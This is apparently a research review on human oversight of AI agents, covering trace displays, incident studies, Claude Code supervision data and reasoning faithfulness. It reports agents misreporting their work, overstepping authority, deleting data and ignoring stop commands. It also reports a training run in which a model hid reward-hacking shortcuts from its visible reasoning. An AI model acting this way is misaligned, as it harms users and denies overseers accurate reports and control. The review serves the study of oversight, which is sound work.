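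| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence out of 7, when they missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the other. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting more right answers.

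The confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for time includes zero, so the new display may not have made people faster. The interval for people's confidence only just excludes zero. Both calculations treat the judgements as independent, but several came from the same person, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study found no clear improvement but cannot rule one out. Many participants also used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. A study of twelve people can reveal a kind of mistake and how people justify it, but it is too small to settle which display is better.

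### Why both long and short traces fail

Suppose the trace for the aquarium task has 60 entries. One records that the agent estimated the child's price, but it looks much like the other 59. A summary might read: "Found the pass prices, found the daily prices, multiplied by four visits and subtracted." This plan is sensible, but the agent made a mistake in carrying out one step, and the summary leaves that out. A reader who checks whether the plan makes sense will therefore approve a wrong answer.

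This is a harder version of the trade-off between information and workload in the Army experiments, because nobody knows beforehand which detail will matter.

Another weakness of the checklist was that the researchers based its ticks on the agent's own trace, even where the trace was wrong. A false entry would therefore have become a green tick, which may help to explain why people felt surer when they missed an error. Checking against the web page itself would have been safer. A list of completed steps also cannot reveal a better source that the agent never opened, and participants complained that they could check individual facts but not whether the search was thorough.

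Watching the agent live does not seem much easier. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Truong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten often watched for mistakes, and some caught one, such as a search in the wrong folder. But most found the traces illegible, and eleven had switched to other work while they waited.

The group then built Sidecar, a side chat that points out decisions the agent has made without being asked. In a test with 16 people, it helped them notice gaps in their instructions, but it also increased their mental workload.

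### What goes wrong when people delegate

Two studies from late 2026 classify failures outside the laboratory. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to pick out failures. It found 6,623, which they sorted into 23 categories. In a sample with human labels, about 95% of the failures the model flagged were real, but it missed about a third of the real failures.

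Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, started from two public databases of AI incidents. They checked 950 candidates against the original reports, kept 695 and identified 12 kinds of failure. Some incidents involved more than one. The categories of the two studies don't match exactly, but they can be grouped roughly like this:

| Problem | Example | Incidents, out of 695 | Reddit failures, out of 6,623 |
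|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | Someone asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing. About 15 years of family photographs disappeared. | 38 | No separate category |
| Misreporting | An agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but one had not changed. | No separate category | 1,148 |
| Overstepped authority | A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. | 261 | 680 |
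| Late return of control | A coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. | 60 | 276 |

The last Reddit figure counts agents that took a consequential step without asking first. The largest Reddit category, agents that kept running without making progress, had 1,017 failures and is not in the table.

These counts do not measure how common each problem is, because Reddit users tend to post about frustrating experiences and incident databases over-represent newsworthy ones. Both sources probably undercount limited visibility, because people can't report what they never noticed. Wang and colleagues also found 152 incidents in which an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people.

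Agents with high autonomy were involved in 54 of the 60 incidents with no time to intervene, but in only 242 of the 695 incidents overall. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from differences like this, though the pattern makes sense, since an agent that works longer between check-ins can finish an irreversible action before anyone looks.

All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both low and high autonomy. Wang and colleagues infer that reducing autonomy changes the form of a failure but does not prevent it. However, their data include only cases that went wrong, so they can't rule out that reducing autonomy makes failures much rarer.

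A better trace would do little about some of these failures, because the operator can already see the problem but can't interrupt the agent. A director at Meta watched an agent start to delete her Gmail inbox and repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept going. It had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and shut it down.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who expected more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). But these are opinions about short written scenarios. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who had not, which may be because people who missed the failure never learned that it had happened.

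### Spoken and visual updates during other work

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a different way to keep people informed while they do something else. Thirty participants solved arithmetic problems while an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had the agent make two random errors in each column. Participants used three displays: an ordinary chat log, the same log with a small window of text updates, and Sidekick.

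Sidekick also has a small window, but this one shows a screenshot on a background that changes from green to red as errors accumulate. When the person returns to the agent, Sidekick replays the latest actions with a spoken summary. While the person is watching, Sidekick reads the agent's reasoning aloud and marks each click on the screen.

| | Chat log | Chat log and text window | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
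| Spreadsheet errors left | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Spreadsheet score | 79 | 69 | 98 |
| Total score, including arithmetic | 148 | 139 | 163 |

Participants left significantly fewer errors with Sidekick than with either alternative, without spending significantly more time checking the agent. Their arithmetic scores and workload did not differ significantly between displays. Sidekick's advantage over the plain chat log in total score was not significant (p = 0.079).

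The size of the advantage also depends on the scoring. A correct entry earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 12, so correcting an error raised the score by 15. The 1.2 fewer errors with Sidekick account for about 18 points of its 19.5-point lead over the chat log on the spreadsheet. Chang and colleagues raised the penalty after participants in pilot tests ignored errors when the penalty was smaller.

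The extra text window did not help. Its colour never changed, and one participant said it "made it seem everything was fine". In interviews, 21 of the 30 participants credited Sidekick's colours with helping them tell how the agent was doing. The colours depended on a second AI model, which compared screenshots from before and after each action, and Sidekick paused the agent after more than eight errors in a row. So participants had an independent error detector as well as a better display, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It also didn't test speech and visuals separately.

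### Does it still help to involve a person?

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) let people message an agent and edit its work at any time while it planned a trip, analysed data or wrote a survey of research papers. Users preferred the results of the best collaborative agents to those of fully autonomous ones in 86% of comparisons for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for the survey. Travel may have shown the largest advantage because travellers have preferences that no agent can look up. People may also like a plan more because they helped to make it.

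Shao and colleagues still found communication failures in 65% of the cases with real users, and failures of situation awareness in 40%.

They also ran the tasks with a language model playing the user, and these teams sometimes failed to finish within the step limit. With GPT-4o, the basic collaborative agent delivered 74.5% of its travel plans, compared with 87.3% for the autonomous agent. The plans the collaborative agent delivered scored higher, at 0.64 against 0.59 out of 1. But if an undelivered plan counts as zero, the autonomous agent scores higher, at 0.52 against 0.48.

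*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two working together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). For example, if a person gets 70% of answers right and an AI system 90%, a team that gets 80% fits both findings. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues misstate this result when they cite it as showing that teams do worse than either alone. Compared with the better partner alone, combinations gained when that partner was the person and lost when it was the AI.

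Most of those experiments predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. They found the same pattern, with human-AI teams showing a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the person or the AI alone. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this is only a correlation. Magentic-UI lets people divide work this way, but someone who only reviews its final answer is not dividing the work.

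### How far stronger models might change the results

Newer models have overtaken all the ones in these studies. Collaborative Gym used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and the tests of Magentic-UI and Sidekick used models from 2024 and 2025.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined records of agents doing computer tasks and counted how often the agents fixed their own mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66%. Sonnet 4.5 also made fewer errors, so the number left unfixed fell from about 1.05 per run to 0.35.

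Gains like this could help more than a better display. With GPT-4o, Magentic-UI completed 72% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a standard set of website tasks. If people caught 13 of every 24 wrong results, as in the third trace study, they would still miss about 13 wrong results in every 100 tasks. An agent that failed at 3% of tasks would leave only three, even if nobody checked.

The third trace study cannot show this benefit, because the researchers made half the answers wrong regardless of the model's usual error rate. In everyday use, people would encounter errors less often and, if Bainbridge was right about monitoring, would probably get worse at catching them. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot.

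Mittal and colleagues found that the mix of complaints changed as models improved. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of complaints about agents ignoring instructions or departing from the plan fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about agents wasting time or money, or stopping too early, rose. They suggest that people may have started to delegate larger tasks.

Some of the aquarium errors came from missing instructions rather than weak reasoning. Admission prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, using the average, the highest price or weekend prices only. A stronger agent might be more likely to ask which calculation a participant wanted, but it could not work that out from the aquarium's website.

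## Coding agents: fewer approvals, more interruptions and a dispute over what is shown

Programmers can check an agent's work more easily than most people who delegate a web task, because they can run the code and see what it does. Much of the evidence about how they check comes from Claude Code, a coding agent that the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025. Many people use it in a terminal, a text-only window.

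Suppose a programmer asks the agent to add refunds to a gym's billing software. The session might go like this:

1. The agent searches the code and asks whether a refund should count in the month of the charge or the month of the refund. She chooses the second.
2. The agent asks permission to change a file, and she approves.
3. She notices it opening files from an old payment system that the gym no longer uses. She presses Escape to stop it and names the right folder.
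4. The agent writes the code, runs the tests and fixes an error. Then it stops to ask for the password to the test database.
5. It reports that all the tests pass. She looks through the changes and accepts them.

Either the user or the agent can start or stop work at almost any point. If the user turns on auto-approval, the agent edits files without asking. The user can still interrupt it while it works, but only if she can see which files it is opening.

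### How people supervise Claude Code

Cat Wu, who heads product for Claude Code, told the programmer Simon Willison in a 2026 interview that people had to watch the first version closely. Wu read every permission request carefully and often refused, asking whether the agent had checked a particular file.

Many users have since stopped approving each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn starts with the user's message and ends when the agent finishes, asks something, or is interrupted by the user.

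Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve actions one at a time and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures don't prove that experienced users watch more closely, because an auto-approved turn may contain more actions and so more chances to interrupt. If experienced users' turns contained nearly twice as many actions as beginners' turns, the two groups would interrupt equally often per action.

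The most experienced users were also unusual. Everyone in this part of the data had signed up within the previous five months, so a user with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The search robots' control switcher got no explanation when operators kept taking control back, but a coding agent often gets one with the interruption. When the agent stopped on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%).

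Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Summaries of the study often misstate the first finding as the agent asking twice as often as people interrupt. Neither finding shows that the agent asked the right questions or asked them at the right time.

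The most favourable evidence for autonomy comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the intervention figure covers all sessions, not just those with the hardest tasks. Anthropic was also improving the agent during those months, which could explain both changes. People can therefore intervene less while results improve, but these figures do not show that intervening less caused the improvement.

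Anthropic also argues people could safely give the agent more autonomy than they do. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests people were gradually trusting the agent with more. However, the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

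These data are observational and come from one company studying its own product. The researchers used Claude itself to judge how complex the tasks were, whether they succeeded and why people interrupted, and privacy rules kept them from checking its judgments against the conversations.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

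People who knew more about the task got the agent to do more with each message. Novices' messages typically led to five actions and experts' messages to twelve. Of the novice sessions, 15% ended in what Anthropic calls verified success, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions at intermediate level or above. This held when the researchers compared sessions with similar kinds of work and estimated value.

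Knowing the task therefore seems to help people direct an autonomous agent, but the measure of success could miss faults in the work. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the person had achieved their aim and found firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. Billing software that ignored refunds could meet that standard if it passed its tests.

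Both studies describe a period when Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), an automated check would soon replace these approvals on most individual and team plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent then looks for another route. Anthropic reports that in its tests, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did.

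Users can still approve some blocked actions, but according to the release notes for 30 October (Anthropic, 2026), they can no longer approve an action that they cannot read in full, for example because the terminal window is too short. If the check allows an action that a user disagrees with, the user has to notice it and interrupt the agent.

### "Read 3 files"

Claude Code used to name each file the agent read. In early 2026, version 2.1.20 replaced the names with a count. In an example from Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, the old display listed package.json, tsconfig.json and README.md, with the number of lines read in each. The new display showed only "Read 3 files", and users had to press a key to see the details.

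Many users objected on the forum Hacker News, in replies to Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. They mainly argued that seeing file names let them notice early when the agent was going wrong. A chief technology officer explained that in a large codebase, files containing the word "payment" may belong to unrelated parts of the business. This user wanted to check the names in the first three seconds and then safely switch to another job. Others said that interrupting the agent early saved tokens, the units of text that count towards a user's quota or bill.

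A user who relies on a screen reader, which reads text aloud, had a more serious complaint. Sighted people can skim a long display, but this user has to listen to every line in order. The count gave too little detail and the detailed mode gave far too much, so the user had to choose between "no information" and "all information".

Another user had noticed Claude Code reading an SSH file, which can hold the keys to other computers, and reported it to Anthropic in January. Someone replied that nobody's security should depend on spotting one line in a large amount of output. A technical barrier would indeed be much safer, but the user could not have noticed the problem without seeing the file name.

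Cherny replied that the agent now produced too much output to show. The first version could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but the current one often ran for minutes, hours or days. Users had complained of feeling overwhelmed, and a terminal has little space and only one font size. The team had tried the new display internally for more than a month, and Cherny said most users preferred it.

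The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Cherny was defending a shorter display, but many of the critics wanted only a few extra words. In the terms Sanneman and colleagues used for explanations, a file name adds very little detail but can contain a lot of useful information. A count is even shorter, but the programmer can learn almost nothing from it about whether the agent is looking in the right place. One user asked what use it was to know that the agent had read two files.

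It is impossible to tell from the forum comments how many users agreed, because people who dislike a change are more likely to write about it. Cherny gave no figures for the preference either. Nobody seems to have measured whether people stopped more mistakes when they could see the names. In the same month, Anthropic advised companies that build agents to give users "trustworthy visibility" into what the agents are doing.

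### What changed after the complaints

Anthropic kept the count as the default but changed verbose mode, an optional setting that had shown nearly everything. It now showed file names and search patterns without the agent's reasoning or the full output of its helper agents. Pressing Ctrl+O revealed the rest. This gave the critics roughly what they had asked for, but it annoyed people who had relied on the old verbose mode. Some critics kept rejecting "verbose mode" because they thought it still meant the old one. Cherny conceded that the team should probably have renamed it.

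An unofficial add-on, *Show File in Collapsed Read*, restores file names to the default display. According to its documentation, the default in mid-2026 showed the names while the agent was reading, then hid them when the line collapsed into "Read 3 files". That brief display may be enough for the technology officer who watches the first three seconds, but it doesn't help someone who returns from another window and wants to know which files the agent has read.

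Some faults would not have shown up in either display. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes Anthropic's explanation of a bug introduced on 26 March. The software was supposed to clear the agent's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful and repetitive. Users had complained for weeks that the agent was getting worse, but a list of files would not have shown them the cause.

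### Wrong code that passed its checks

Seeing the agent's work is only the first step in checking it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they can see all the code. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

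Participants could read and edit the code, reopen the requirements, run their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could not move on until the checks passed, so they had to deal with the visible failures. The study gives no comparable detection rate for those failures.

One task was to add up gym members' charges. The silent defect made the program ignore refunds. If a member paid $50 and then got $50 back, the balance should have been zero, but the program would give $50. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this. A participant had to test a refund or find the mistake in the code.

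Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues used the participants' messages, tests and edits to work out how far each attempt got:

| Furthest point reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
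| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts, participants did no recorded check aimed at the particular task, though most of them did check something. Some, for example, asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what might be wrong with it. In another five attempts, participants misread the evidence on the screen.

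In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts, participants still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a full point higher, on average, for the one they fixed. Successful attempts also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones.

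These results separate hidden information from poor checking, two explanations that are hard to tell apart in the 737 and nuclear cases. Nothing hid the defective code, so most of the failures came from checking too little or checking the wrong thing. Participants also had to understand the code they could see. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. The activity records do not capture silent reading, so some participants may have studied the faulty line without seeing what was wrong.

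Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 attempts, but only one person in 12 fixed a scheduling program that merged two classes when one ended exactly when the next began. The overall fix rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their first three tasks. They checked about as often as before, but more of them recognised the defect. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the improvement. One participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

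A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks in the two groups differed. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

Participants also had less reason to be careful than they would at work, and one said the tasks felt low-stakes. On the other hand, two-thirds of the agent's answers were wrong, which should have made participants more suspicious than they would be of an agent that is usually right. The study did not compare different displays. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest building tools that list untested requirements, and such a list might have led more participants to try a refund.

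### Does the displayed reasoning match what the agent does?

Many coding agents can also show the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. In April 2026, Cherny confirmed in another post that Claude Code now hid this reasoning by default because most people did not look at it. Hiding it also made the agent respond faster, since the software no longer had to summarize the reasoning for display. Users could turn the summaries back on.

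Some people missed seeing the agent's reasoning. Developers at workshops in London worried about accountability and pointed out that the reasoning had disappeared, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. In the replies to Cherny, one user described stopping the agent whenever its reasoning went in the wrong direction. Another had set up a program to interrupt it at the word "pragmatic", which in that user's experience meant a poor fix was coming. But a third had often seen the agent write confused reasoning and then do the right thing.

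Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer or action. One of the replies quotes earlier Anthropic research that tested this with hints. The researchers confirmed that models had used a hint to reach an answer, then counted how often the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

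Training can make reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that only works for the test cases. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

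- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start of training, it took 126 by the end. The number mentioned in its reasoning fell from about 89 to about 80, while the number left out rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have counted fewer shortcuts even though it was taking more.

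In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible to the training process, the model wrote about shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the drop, but not that it caused the increase in shortcuts. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

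Even at the end of that run, the model's reasoning mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading it would have caught many of them. An admission in the reasoning is a good reason for a programmer to look closer, but the lack of one does not show that the code is sound. File names have the advantage that Claude Code takes them from the record of what the agent opened, so they do not depend on what the model writes about itself.
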